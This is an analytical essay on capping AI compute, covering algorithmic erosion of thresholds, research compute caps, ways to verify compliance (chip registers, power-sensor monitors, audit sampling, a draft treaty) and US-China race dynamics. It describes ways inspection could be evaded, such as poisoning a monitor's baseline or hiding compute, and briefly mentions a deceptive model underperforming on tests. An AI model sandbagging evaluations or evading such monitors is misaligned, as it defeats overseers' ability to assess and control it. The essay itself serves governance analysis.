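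Cohere recommends "dynamic" thresholds that change over time. Whether they should rise or fall depends on the purpose of the rule. Heim and Koessler suggest that a threshold could follow the largest model in existence, so that it always covers the leading developers. That threshold would rise as companies used more compute. But a cap meant to hold capability constant has to fall as algorithms improve.

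### Lowering the cap

Governments could counter erosion by lowering a training cap on a schedule. EU law already lets the European Commission amend its compute threshold to reflect better algorithms, so this kind of adjustment has a legal precedent. A falling cap is also less harsh on developers than it sounds, because if the regulator estimates h correctly, they can keep training models as capable as before, at lower cost.

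As algorithms improve, most of the extra work falls on the regulator. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a model that took 10,000 H100 chips to train in 2022 and would take only about 1,000 two years later. Inspectors would then have to watch much smaller groups of chips, and far more organisations own 1,000 chips than 10,000. Heim and Koessler describe a dilemma with thresholds too. If regulators lower the threshold, the rules start to burden start-ups and universities, but if they leave it where it is, more capable models escape the rules.

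Outsiders also don't know how fast the leading companies are becoming more efficient. Cunningham and colleagues list this among the biggest unknowns that company data could resolve. Suppose a government assumes an eight-month halving time and lowers its cap from 10²⁶ to 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP over two years, but efficiency actually grows tenfold a year, as Ho guesses. Developers under the cap could then train models that would have taken 1.25 × 10²⁷ FLOP with the original methods, more than twelve times what the government meant to allow. Mandatory reporting of efficiency gains would help, although companies regard their best methods as trade secrets and would have a reason to understate their gains.

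A falling cap also allows a larger jump in training compute when it ends than a fixed cap does. This is a form of compute overhang, in which computing power that developers weren't allowed to use for training becomes available all at once. If the compute available for training kept doubling every six months, the largest runs could grow 16-fold when a fixed cap ended after two years. If the cap had fallen to an eighth of its original level by then, they could grow 128-fold.

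The blogger felipecalerof argues in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* that a growing overhang also makes a cap harder to enforce, because more people could break it and each would gain more. A long cap might partly correct this, since companies that can't use more chips for training may order fewer. The AI Futures Project's allocation rules would weaken that effect, because companies could still use new chips to serve customers.

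### Slowing the search for better algorithms

Caps on research compute could make h longer. felipecalerof estimates that final training runs take only about a tenth of the compute that a company uses for research and development. The estimate is based mainly on one company in one year, but if it is roughly right, a training cap would not limit most of the experiments that produce better algorithms. He would therefore cap total research compute, tax companies that come close to the limit, and add a training cap in case a company used its whole allowance on one enormous model.

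In Gan's model, cutting research compute to a quarter halves the pace of research. The compute needed to reach a given capability would then halve every sixteen months instead of every eight. After two years, a training run at a fixed compute cap could match what would have taken 2.8 times the cap at the start, instead of eight times.

This only works if finding better algorithms takes a lot of compute, and the evidence is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues argue that researchers can overlook a valuable idea if they test it only on small models. For example, the improved recipe for balancing model size and data performed about as well as the old one in the range that researchers first tested, and did better only in larger models. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". A company with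 little research compute would find it hard to tell which innovations work at large scale.

The transformer is a counterexample because its advantage was eightfold even in small experiments. Researchers could have discovered it under a strict cap, although they would have needed more compute to see its full value. The training contest is another counterexample, since its participants have kept finding improvements with eight chips. Gundlach found that the gains were similar in a model twelve times larger, though the contest's founder has said that some of the tricks are unlikely to work at greater scales. A cap on research compute would probably make algorithms improve considerably more slowly, but they would still improve.

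felipecalerof concedes that a company could evade a cap on research compute by labeling research as customer service, and that it is often unclear whether an activity such as generating synthetic data counts as research. Companies also learn from each other and from published papers, so a cap on the leading companies would do little to slow ideas that come from elsewhere. Barnett thinks governments would have to restrict some kinds of research directly to hold AI back for more than a few months. That would be much more intrusive than counting chips, and many people who would tolerate a compute cap would reject it.

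AI models that do research themselves would erode a compute cap faster, and there are signs that they already speed up some of the work. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, the share of working days on which contributors to OpenAI's Codex project completed very demanding pieces of code rose from about 2 percent to about 8 percent in the year to mid-2026. If automation doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, the compute needed for a given capability would halve every four months instead of every eight. After two years, a fixed cap would then allow models that would originally have needed 64 times as much compute.

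Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate whether this process can already sustain itself. In their model, progress would keep accelerating without more compute or staff if each one-point gain on an index of AI capabilities made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Their rough estimate of the actual effect is 9 percent, and they think it has been rising. They also warn that a shortage of compute for experiments, which a cap on research compute would try to create, could hold the process back.

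A training cap alone would do little to limit automated research, because AI systems that do research run on inference compute. A research compute cap would cover them, as long as it counted the compute developers use to run models internally. This makes the case for the broader cap stronger as AI takes over more of the research.

### Which compute rules survive

A fixed cap on training compute can't keep capability below some level permanently, because algorithms keep improving, but it can delay progress briefly. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, a developer held at 10²⁶ FLOP could after a year match what would have taken 2.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the start. That is less than the roughly 4 × 10²⁶ that growth in compute alone would have allowed, and much less than the two combined. If Ho's tenfold guess is right, the cap would still prevent the growth in compute,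 but capability would soon pass any fixed danger line.

A falling cap can last longer, but it requires closer surveillance and better information about companies' methods, and it creates a larger overhang. It fails once a dangerous model takes so little compute that nobody can watch all the chips that could train it. Caps on research compute are the least vulnerable to the argument because they target the research that produces better algorithms, though officials would have to decide which work counts as research. A cap on a company's total compute would cover inference too, but better algorithms would still let the company do more with the same chips each year. Thresholds remain useful for choosing which models to test, if regulators update them and don't assume that every model below them is safe.

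Limits on capability don't erode in this way, which gives developers a sound technical reason to prefer them. However, Heim and Koessler point out that nobody can measure a model's capabilities until there is a model to test, whereas a company knows roughly how much compute a training run will take before it starts. They also warn that a company or a deceptive model could deliberately underperform on tests. Someone worried about what a model might do during training would want a limit that applies before training starts, even if it is imprecise.

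Amodei guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, yet he still supports export controls. The findings on scale could reconcile these positions. If algorithms improve most for those with the most compute, denying chips to a rival also denies it some of the benefit of better algorithms. But a cap on research compute at home would then slow algorithmic progress.

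## Could anyone check that a compute limit is being kept?

A cap on research compute restrains a company only if an outsider can tell how much of its compute goes to research. The regulator, auditor or rival government doing the checking has to establish where the chips are, how heavily they are used and what they are used for.

Some compute limits are easier to check than others. To enforce a ceiling on the number of chips, inspectors only have to find and count them. For a training compute cap, they must also add up the operations in each training run and distinguish training from inference, which is difficult because both use the same chips and much of the same arithmetic. Reinforcement learning also mixes the two, because a model produces answers and then learns from them. For a research compute cap, inspectors have to know the purpose of the work, which is the hardest thing to see from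 outside. An experiment meant to make a model safer can run almost the same code as one meant to make it more capable. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a "large leap" from locating a data centre to determining how its owner uses it.

They divide the job into checking the compute that a developer declares and searching for compute that it doesn't. A cheat will choose whichever route is least well guarded, so the chance of catching one is roughly

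P(caught) = min(P₁, P₂, …)

where each P is the chance of detection on one route. Suppose auditors would catch 95 percent of false records in declared data centres but find only 40 percent of hidden ones. The number that matters is then 40 percent. Several independent methods can still strengthen a single route. If six methods each had a 30 percent chance of noticing a violation, the chance that at least one would notice it is 1 − 0.7⁶, or 88 percent. Baker and colleagues describe six such layers, some built into chips, some attached to them and some relying on people.

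### Finding and counting the chips

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, gives the most detailed plan for registering chips and includes a complete draft treaty. Each country would have 120 days to find every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s (worth about $500,000 in total in 2025) and bring it into a facility open to inspection. The country would also submit a register of the chips' locations, types and serial numbers, update it at least every 90 days, and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips.

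Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory. This would be fairly easy because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, produces about 90 percent of the most advanced processors. Chips already in use would be harder to track. Scher and colleagues reject tracking only new ones, because the danger depends on how many chips are unmonitored, even if they are a small share of the world's total. They also doubt that voluntary declarations would be enough, since the United States and China would each assume that the other was hiding chips.

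A register records where the declared chips are, but it can't prove that none are missing, and undeclared clusters are harder to find the smaller they are. The MIRI team thinks intelligence agencies could probably locate data centres down to about 10,000 H100s. It is unsure about 1,000, and expects clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. The International Atomic Energy Agency already monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, but no international body does the same for AI chips.

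### Watching the data centre

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can measure power, heat and network traffic without reading what the chips compute. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, November 2026) tested how much can be inferred from electric current alone. Kimpson used a coil that senses current from outside the wire to record 23.4 hours of a chip idling, training models and running inference. A statistical model trained only on the permitted work, idling and inference, flagged whatever looked different.

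The model flagged at least 99.9 percent of the time windows that contained forbidden training, including training that Kimpson disguised in five ways. It also detected all 188 episodes of training that Kimpson hid among declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

That is a very good result for such a simple sensor, but it depends on an honest baseline. If the operator secretly trains a model while inspectors are recording what permitted work looks like, the monitor can later fail to raise any alarm during hidden training. At one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, a data centre with 100,000 chips would also produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to look for patterns across many chips. The method separates training from inference, which helps with a training cap but doesn't show why a company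 is training.

Network taps could reveal more by intercepting the data that chips exchange, which inspectors then compare with what the operator said the chips were doing. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes an inspection system based on taps so that rival states would not need a chip they both trust. Baker and colleagues think some versions could be fitted to existing hardware, though the strongest need redesigned equipment next to the chips.

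Inspectors could also restrict what a data centre can do. With the methods of 2025, training needed much faster connections between chips than inference did, so a centre with slow connections could run models for customers but could hardly train a large one.

Cloud companies can do some of this checking now. According to *Governing Through the Cloud*, they mostly have enough non-confidential information to tell how much compute a customer's workload uses and whether it is large-scale training or inference. Anthropic rents much of its compute from such companies, so a regulator could check Anthropic's figures with them. Google owns its data centres, so a regulator would need another source to check its figures.

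### Checking what a developer declares

Sensor readings are more useful when inspectors have a claim to compare them with. In the approach Baker and colleagues describe, a developer records the code, data and model behind each job. Inspectors pick some jobs, rerun parts of them on a small cluster that both sides have secured, and check whether the results match. They then add up the compute in all the declared jobs and compare the total with an estimate, based on power meters and other sensors, of how much computing the chips did. A gap between the two means some work is missing from the records.

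Sampling makes this affordable. If inspectors rerun a randomly chosen fraction f of the jobs, and n of the records are false, the chance of picking at least one false record is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If inspectors check a random 1 percent of records, a cheat who falsifies 300 of them has a 95 percent chance of being caught. A cheat who falsifies only ten has a 90 percent chance of escaping, but ten ordinary jobs also allow much less forbidden research. A single false record could hide one enormous training run, so inspectors would want to check every large job.

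Rerunning a job shows whether it was what the developer said it was. It doesn't reveal jobs on chips that nobody knows about, and it requires access to code and data that companies guard closely. In 2025, engineers still had to develop suitable sensors, tamper-proof enclosures, trusted clusters and tests for faked code and data. Security features inside the chips could eventually give the clearest view. The MIRI team thought versions that would withstand a capable state would realistically take two to five years, and knew of no significant recent progress towards them.

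Work on verification picked up in 2026. In May, the *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) brought together more than 100 researchers and engineers to study how outsiders could get trustworthy evidence about AI systems without unrestricted access to them. But on December 1, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, surveyed the recent work in *Recent work on AI workload verification* and judged that the technical tools still weren't ready to deploy. The survey concluded that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Under the draft treaty, too, owners must switch off their chips if inspectors can't establish what the chips are doing.

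A complete halt to training is easier to check than a cap. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, distinguishes confirming that chips run only permitted models from confirming that training stays within an agreed amount. The second is arguably harder, but a cap that allows smaller training runs requires it. Lui worries that the field is putting too much of its effort into the easier problem.

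People can supply some of the missing evidence. Whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work need little new technology, and Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes ready to use. How well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* is more optimistic, and argues that inspectors with access to staff, hardware and records could make it extremely difficult to run unapproved training unnoticed. But inspectors can only catch cheating in buildings they can enter. A secret state project would not admit them, and its small, carefully chosen staff would be less likely to report a violation.

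### Verified compute disclosure

None of the sensors can show whether an experiment is safety research or capability research. Verified compute disclosure addresses that question using a company's own records. A developer reports how it divides its compute among uses, and an outside auditor checks the report. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes such disclosure as the first step towards slowing AI development.

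Larsen and Dean worked out the procedure a week later. The company logs every job, recording the person or account responsible, the type of chip, the chip hours used, and the code, data or model involved. It converts the hours into a common unit, because newer chips do more per hour. Staff and AI classifiers then sort the jobs by purpose and estimate how much compute sat idle. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimated error rate and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it didn't count as capability research. An auditor verifies the result.

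Larsen and Dean count work as capability research if it improves capabilities at all, even when it also improves safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would likewise rather count harmless work by mistake than miss work that speeds up AI. They note that a regulator could avoid the problem by counting everything an AI company does, but this would leave no protected room for safety research or for serving the public. They accept that any narrower boundary will be fuzzy, and aim for one that reasonable experts would mostly apply the same way.

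Part of what such a check requires already exists. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offered compute allocation as one of three public measures of the pace of AI development, and the company planned to let outside evaluators monitor it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that, by the company's own estimates for one week in July, safety work took about 6 percent of its research and development compute and AI-driven research took about 12 percent. These estimates fall well short of a fortnightly audit, but a company that can produce them has presumably built some of the necessary records.

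Larsen and Dean don't think their basic procedure would withstand the pressure of a real slowdown, when a company would gain a lot by misreporting. They believe auditors could limit the error to about 6 percent with additional measures. If this means 6 percentage points of total compute, a company under a 15 percent research cap could use 21 percent without detection. In Gan's model, where the pace of research follows the square root of research compute, cutting research's share from 64 to 15 percent reduces the pace to 48 percent of its earlier level. At a 21 percent share, the pace would be 57 percent of that level. Cheating would recover some of the lost pace, but most of the slowdown would remain, so a research cap can tolerate fairly imperfect auditing.

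### MIRI's draft agreement

A ban on dangerous training leaves less room for error. The MIRI treaty would prohibit new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, which is a hundredth of the 10²⁶ threshold common in American policy and slightly less than some near-frontier models of 2025 had used. Older models above the limit could stay in use, but could receive no more than 10²³ FLOP of further training. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to submit its code and data in advance and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Runs below 10²² FLOP would be unrestricted.

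The cluster rule follows from those lines. At realistic but optimistic efficiency, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so an unregistered cluster of legal size is too slow to be much use for forbidden training. But at the same efficiency, 1,000 hidden H100s would cross the ban line of 10²⁴ in about 12 days, and the MIRI team is unsure that anyone would find a cluster of that size. If the line were at 10²⁶, those chips would need more than three years. Inspectors could enforce the higher cap with much coarser methods, though it would permit much more capable models.

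As algorithms improve, inspectors would have to watch smaller clusters. At the threefold yearly gain that Scher and colleagues assume, the work of 16 chips would need about five after a year and less than one after three. The treaty therefore also restricts research on more efficient training methods, training spread across unmonitored sites, and better AI chips. Governments would interview researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The MIRI team thinks this is manageable because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, but it calls such restrictions controversial and normally a bad idea. The team would also rather limit capability than compute, but nobody can reliably predict capability before training.

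In their draft, Scher and colleagues treat inference as the lesser problem because the models of August 2025 didn't seem able to advance AI research much. That assumption has held up poorly, since by Anthropic's estimate AI-driven work took up about an eighth of the company's research compute by July 2026. Scher and colleagues also warned that checking whether existing models were doing dangerous research would be much harder than checking for new training. They thought their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but acknowledged that the political will didn't exist.

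### Doubts at home and abroad

OpenAI's founders doubted in 2023 that even global surveillance could reliably stop superintelligence. The frontier employees' letter of July 2026 was more hopeful but implied a similar doubt. It did not ask governments to use existing tools for pacing AI development, as the employees would have done if they thought such tools already existed.

Both statements concern agreements between countries, where the doubts are strongest. A state that wants to hide a project can use its intelligence service, silence witnesses and keep inspectors out. Foreign inspectors may also learn military or commercial secrets from the code they examine. The nuclear powers faced similar difficulties. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 the American and Soviet positions on a comprehensive nuclear test ban differed by a single number. The treaty they signed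 that year left underground tests legal because such tests were hard to detect. An agreement on AI could likewise begin with the largest data centres and leave out activity that nobody can yet detect.

Within its own country, a government can demand records, question employees under oath and protect whistleblowers. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant. Larsen and Dean want compute disclosures to be included in companies' financial reports or required by law, so that a false figure would have consequences. A developer could still rent chips abroad or pass research off as something else, but doing so would involve many employees and suppliers, any of whom might reveal it.

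The United Nations' *Verification of frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things inspectors can verify now or could verify soon. That seems about right for a domestic cap. Doubts about verification are a good reason to expect trouble with a treaty between the United States and China, but a much weaker reason to leave a domestic research cap out of a safety plan, unless the developer's real worry is that foreign rivals could ignore the cap.

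### Would the preferred tools be easier to check?

Lifland argues that nearly every restriction on the inputs to AI research depends on accounting for compute, including those not written in terms of compute. For example, during a waiting period, a company may not use a new model to improve later ones. An auditor has to check that none of the company's internal jobs uses the model this way, that the company isn't getting the same help through models it serves to the public, and that it has no chips the auditor can't see. If the company may use the new model for safety work in the meantime, the auditor must also separate safety research from capability research, as under a research cap.

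The same applies to safeguards. A rule that developers must monitor their AI agents does little if they can run unmonitored agents on chips that nobody has counted. If a regulator halts training because safeguards are missing, somebody has to confirm that training has stopped in every data centre.

| Rule | What somebody must check | What happens if the company hides compute |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before public release | That the public model is the one testers saw | Little, as long as the rule covers only release |
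| A limit on the capability of any model | That no stronger model exists inside the company | The company can build one unseen |
| A waiting period | Which models do internal research, and for what purpose | The company can use the new model early |
| Approval before large training runs | That nobody has started an unapproved run | The company can train without approval |
| A research compute cap | How the company divides its compute by purpose | Research speeds up according to the amount hidden |
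| A ceiling on the number of chips | How many chips the company has | The company exceeds the ceiling |

Lifland's argument is strongest for waiting periods and for limits on what companies may build. It is weaker for tests before release, because anyone can see that a company has released a model. But a release rule doesn't slow work inside the company, where a model would help build its successor.

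Lifland grants that a delay to one large training run may be easier to confirm than a full division of compute by purpose, but expects the delay to achieve less. Researchers would keep finding better methods while they waited, and the company could apply them all at once when training resumed. Those methods could also spread to rivals. To prevent this build-up, a regulator would have to slow the research as well, which would again require compute accounting.

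A company can also adopt either a waiting period or a research cap voluntarily and ask the public to trust it. If the public stops trusting it, doubts about verification apply to both, so they can't explain why a developer would choose one over the other. A more specific objection to a research cap is that safety research is hard to separate from capability research, but a waiting period that exempts safety work requires the same distinction.

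Inspectors could enforce a ceiling on the number of chips without learning what any chip computes, so developers should prefer it to other compute limits if difficulty of checking is their main objection. Amodei relies on this advantage when he asks for export controls against China, but the developers' plans contain no such ceiling for their own companies. They may have other reasons to dislike one, since it would restrict all uses of chips, including customer service and safety research, and would cut their profits sooner than any other limit.

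## Would a compute limit hand the lead to a rival?

A company that accepts a compute limit may fall behind another company, and a country that imposes one may fall behind another country. A national law can remove much of the worry about domestic competitors because it can bind every company in the country, but it doesn't bind companies abroad.

### A cap as a game for two players

Suppose two developers, A and B, must each either cap their compute or keep scaling. The payoffs in this table are invented, with A's listed first.

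| | B caps | B scales |
|---|---|---|
| A caps | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A scales | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B caps, A gets 4 by scaling and 3 by capping. If B scales, A gets 2 by scaling and nothing by capping. A therefore scales whatever it expects B to do, and B reasons the same way. Each ends up with 2 when both could have had 3 by capping, a situation game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma.

Individual engineers reason like this too. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) quotes Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese developer DeepSeek, who expects AI to match him at his own speciality within a year. He writes that if he slowed the work down, other companies' models would end his career anyway, so he has "no choice but to join the cruel arms race".

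These payoffs explain why a developer would refuse to cap its compute alone, but not why it would refuse an enforceable cap on both developers. If neither can break the agreement, either both cap and get 3 each or neither does and they get 2 each, so both prefer the cap. A developer with these payoffs should turn down a voluntary limit and lobby for a compulsory one.

Enforcement doesn't have to be perfect. If an inspector catches a cheat with probability p and the penalty costs F points, cheating on a partner who complies is worth 4 − pF. The cap holds as long as

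pF > 1

With a 40 percent chance of detection, the penalty must exceed 2.5 points to deter cheating. A government can impose that on a company by fining it or shutting its data centres. No government stands above two rival states, so each can punish the other only by scaling again. Cheating then gains a state one point now (4 instead of 3) and loses it one point in every later round (2 instead of 3), so it can expect to lose more than it gains if the chance of another round is always above one half. But if the winner of one round wins for good, retaliation comes too late. President Trump seemed to see AI that way in September 2026, when he said that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

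Now suppose that each side likes mutual restraint best.

| | B caps | B scales |
|---|---|---|
| A caps | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A scales | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Each player now does better by capping if the other caps, so an agreement needs much less punishment to hold. Each still needs reassurance that the other will cap, because a player who caps while the other scales gets nothing. If A thinks B will cap with probability p, capping is worth 4p and scaling is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), so A should cap only if p is above two thirds. Two governments that both wanted to slow down could still race if each doubted that the other would cap.

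Beliefs about danger can turn the prisoner's dilemma into this more hopeful game. If scaling alone earns 4 points when the AI stays under control and nothing when it doesn't, its expected value falls below 3 points once the chance of losing control exceeds 25 percent. In one worked example, the AI Futures Project puts the chance of an irreversible AI takeover at 75 percent if development runs at full speed, which would cut the expected value to 1 point.

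Even at 75 percent, though, scaling remains the better answer to a rival who scales, because a country gets half a point if both scale and zero if it caps alone. But capping alone might be worth more than zero to a country far enough ahead to stay secure, and if it were worth more than racing, that country should cap whatever its rival did. The argument about rivals therefore depends on how large the lead is and how bad it would be to lose it.

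### Why Amodei wants China to have fewer chips

Amodei thinks losing the lead would be very bad. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he writes that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or put it in the hands of authoritarian powers. He calls a Chinese lead a "grave danger" to the United States and the world. According to The Decoder, he discusses fully autonomous drone armies and AI as an instrument of tyranny in his June essay. In a May 2026 paper about two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic argued more broadly that democracies must lead in AI because the countries that lead can shape the rules and norms that govern it.

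Export controls are his main means of keeping that lead. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the September essay asks Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres outside China. Amodei believes these measures could significantly widen the American lead over the next three to five years, when he expects AI to matter most geopolitically.

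The obvious objection is that Chinese developers can make up for missing chips with better methods. Amodei answered it in early 2025, after DeepSeek had alarmed Washington with a strong, cheap model. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he argued that falling costs make the controls more important. Suppose a billion dollars used to buy an acceptable model, and now $10 million does. A billion dollars now buys a much better one, so there is more at stake in keeping a rival from spending it. In symbols, if capability grows with the logarithm of compute C multiplied by algorithmic efficiency E, and both countries know the same methods, the gap between them is

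log(E × C₁) − log(E × C₂) = log(C₁ / C₂)

Efficiency cancels out. Better algorithms raise both countries' models and leave the gap where it was.

This is a good argument for export controls, but it rests on the same premise as a domestic cap, that a developer with less compute makes less progress, other things equal. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces American chip controls partly to the idea of compute governance, which also gave rise to proposals for caps. Anthropic's May paper calls compute "the most important ingredient for developing frontier AI models". Anyone who believes that should expect a limit on American research compute to slow American research.

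Export controls and a domestic compute cap have different goals, and one can consistently want the first without the second. But export controls make a cap less risky, because a country that has denied its rival chips can slow down for longer without losing its lead. Amodei wants both a slower pace at home and a wider lead over China.

Some critics doubt the race framing altogether. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that the race story serves the companies that tell it. It describes a full-page *Washington Post* advertisement, "America Must Win the AI War", that Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, ran the day after attending Trump's inauguration. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* compares Anthropic's confidence about this competition to religious dogma. The critics may be right about the companies' motives and still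 be wrong about the danger. But even if Amodei is right about China, the conclusion that America can't slow down also depends on numbers.

### How far behind China is

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project put America's lead at about four to eight months. According to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, Chinese models are by some measures just as capable as American ones and often cheaper to use. Any figure for the lag therefore depends on the tasks tested and on whether unreleased models count.

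The AI Futures Project thinks that if American companies paused, China would take about a year to close its lag of a few months, because much of its progress comes from distilling American models and using American algorithms. Chinese companies would soon run out of things to copy. The estimate implies that China would progress at a third to two thirds of its present pace, making four to eight months' worth of progress in twelve months.

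Official statements give some support to the claim about copying. In September, the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to distil models such as Claude and GPT. China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless in Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), but it defended distillation as normal practice and said that some American companies had distilled Chinese models. Both governments accept that distillation happens, but they disagree about how much of it goes on and whether it is wrong.

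How long a lead lasts depends on the difference between the two countries' speeds. If L is the lead in months of progress at today's pace, and c and u are the future Chinese and American paces as multiples of today's, then China draws level after

L / (c − u) months

In Gan's model, cutting research's share of compute from 64 to 15 percent reduces the pace to 48 percent of its original level. The table is based on a six-month lead. The Chinese paces below 1 are assumptions about how much China would slow down if it had weaker American models to copy.

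| American policy | American pace | Chinese pace | China draws level after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete halt, no effect on China | 0 | 1 | 6 months |
| Complete halt, China slows by half | 0 | 0.5 | 12 months |
| 15 percent research cap, no effect on China | 0.48 | 1 | about 11½ months |
| 15 percent research cap, China slows by a quarter | 0.48 | 0.75 | about 22 months |

These are rough estimates of how long the lead would take to disappear, and most American officials would want to lift a cap before then. Still, it seems a domestic cap could run for several months to a year without giving up the lead. The AI Futures Project similarly estimates that domestic limits can gain about a year at most, whereas an international agreement could gain years and possibly decades.

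Poor security could shorten any of these periods. American developers can't yet keep a determined state from stealing their models, so if they race ahead, China could get the most dangerous ones almost as soon as they exist. For that reason, the AI Futures Project thinks slowing capability work while rushing to improve security might give America a larger lead.

### Forethought's case that America can afford it

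*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), from the research group Forethought, examines the question most directly. Parrack assumes that pacing is good for safety and considers only how it would affect American security. The pacing he has in mind, such as a cap on research compute, would let developers keep selling AI to customers. He was unsure at first, but concludes that American security could probably withstand it, because America's real advantage is its lead of several years in compute, not its lead of a few months in research.

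He puts the compute advantage at about nine to one for the two countries as a whole, and at about 3.5 to one for a leading American developer against its Chinese counterpart. More compute lets a developer run more experiments and more AI researchers at once, but research doesn't divide neatly among them. A 3.5-fold advantage might therefore make research only about 1.9 times as fast. (The square root of 3.5 is about 1.87, so Parrack's figure agrees closely with Gan's model.)

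America could spend this advantage in several ways. A developer could match its Chinese counterpart's research with a fraction of its compute, or spend twice as much on research as the Chinese and extend its lead, and put the rest into safety, security and customers. Parrack also calculates what would remain for other work. If China has one unit of compute and puts half of it into research, and America has nine units and matches that half, then

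(9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 17

America would have 17 times as much compute left as China to run AI in the economy and the armed forces. Parrack thinks this extra AI labour would be a large strategic advantage, including for defence against Chinese AI attacks, even if research went at the same speed in both countries.

He suspects that pacing may not even slow development much. OpenAI lost weeks to months in 2026 to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. A steadier pace could be as fast overall as a sprint if it avoids such setbacks.

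His figures are less reassuring when applied to a particular cap. If every American developer could use only 15 percent of its compute for research while Chinese developers used 64 percent, the American side would need more than 64 / 15, or about 4.3, times as much total compute to stay ahead in research compute. The country as a whole would easily stay ahead, with about twice China's research compute. The leading American developer, which has 3.5 times as much total compute as its Chinese counterpart, would narrowly fall behind. It would go from researching almost twice as fast as that counterpart to researching about 9 percent slower. A cap of 18 percent would give the two companies about equal research compute. A cap of 37 percent would give the American company twice as much, and a government worried about China could start with that cap.

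The 1.9 figure is hard to reconcile with an American lead of only a few months. If American developers had been researching almost twice as fast as Chinese ones, their lead should be growing quickly. The small lead suggests either that China copies a great deal or that compute speeds up research less than Parrack thinks. If China copies, America loses less of its lead by pacing, because slower American progress also slows China. If compute matters less, America has a smaller advantage to give up, but a cap on research compute also slows it less.

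Parrack considers three objections: that China might pool its compute when America can't, that export controls might fail, and that America might lose its lead by accident.

The pooling objection is serious. If four equal companies held all of China's compute, a leading American developer with 3.5 times the compute of each would have about 88 percent of China's total. A single Chinese national project would therefore have more compute than any one American company, even without a cap. If a cap limited the American company to using 15 percent of its compute for research, while the Chinese project used 64 percent, the American company would have only about a fifth as much research compute. The nine-to-one advantage helps only if American companies can share results or combine their efforts, and Amodei warns that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government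 support.

Export controls were already loosening by the time Parrack wrote. An analysis from Fudan University, in Shanghai, says the US moved from blanket restrictions towards selective approval around the time the American and Chinese presidents met in May 2026, when the US Commerce Department reportedly approved purchases of Nvidia's H200 chips. If America's overall advantage fell from 9:1 to below about 4:1, a 15 percent cap would leave the US as a whole with less research compute than China, so a government that wanted both the cap and the lead would have to stop the chip sales.

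A government could avoid losing the lead by accident if it lifted the cap once China came within, say, two months. The AI Futures Project also counts on America being able to speed up again. Lifting the cap in time depends on knowing how good China's best unreleased models are, which is hard, so the government would want to act early. How fast a country can speed up also depends on the kind of limit. A research cap leaves the chips in the data centres, where companies can quickly switch them back to research, but after a ceiling on the number of chips, a country would have to build new data centres before it could catch up.

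### What Beijing has said

The Chinese government replied to Amodei through its foreign ministry, whose spokesperson Guo Jiakun warned on September 14, two days after the essay, that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. The commerce ministry had issued its statement about distillation on September 9, before the essay appeared. That statement accused America of seeking a "computing power monopoly" and promised countermeasures if America suppressed Chinese AI companies, but it also said China was willing to hold constructive talks on AI risks. Stan says the commerce ministry also replied to the essay, more harshly, by calling it further proof that America was pursuing technological hegemony, but the ministry had already used almost the same words in the September 9 statement.

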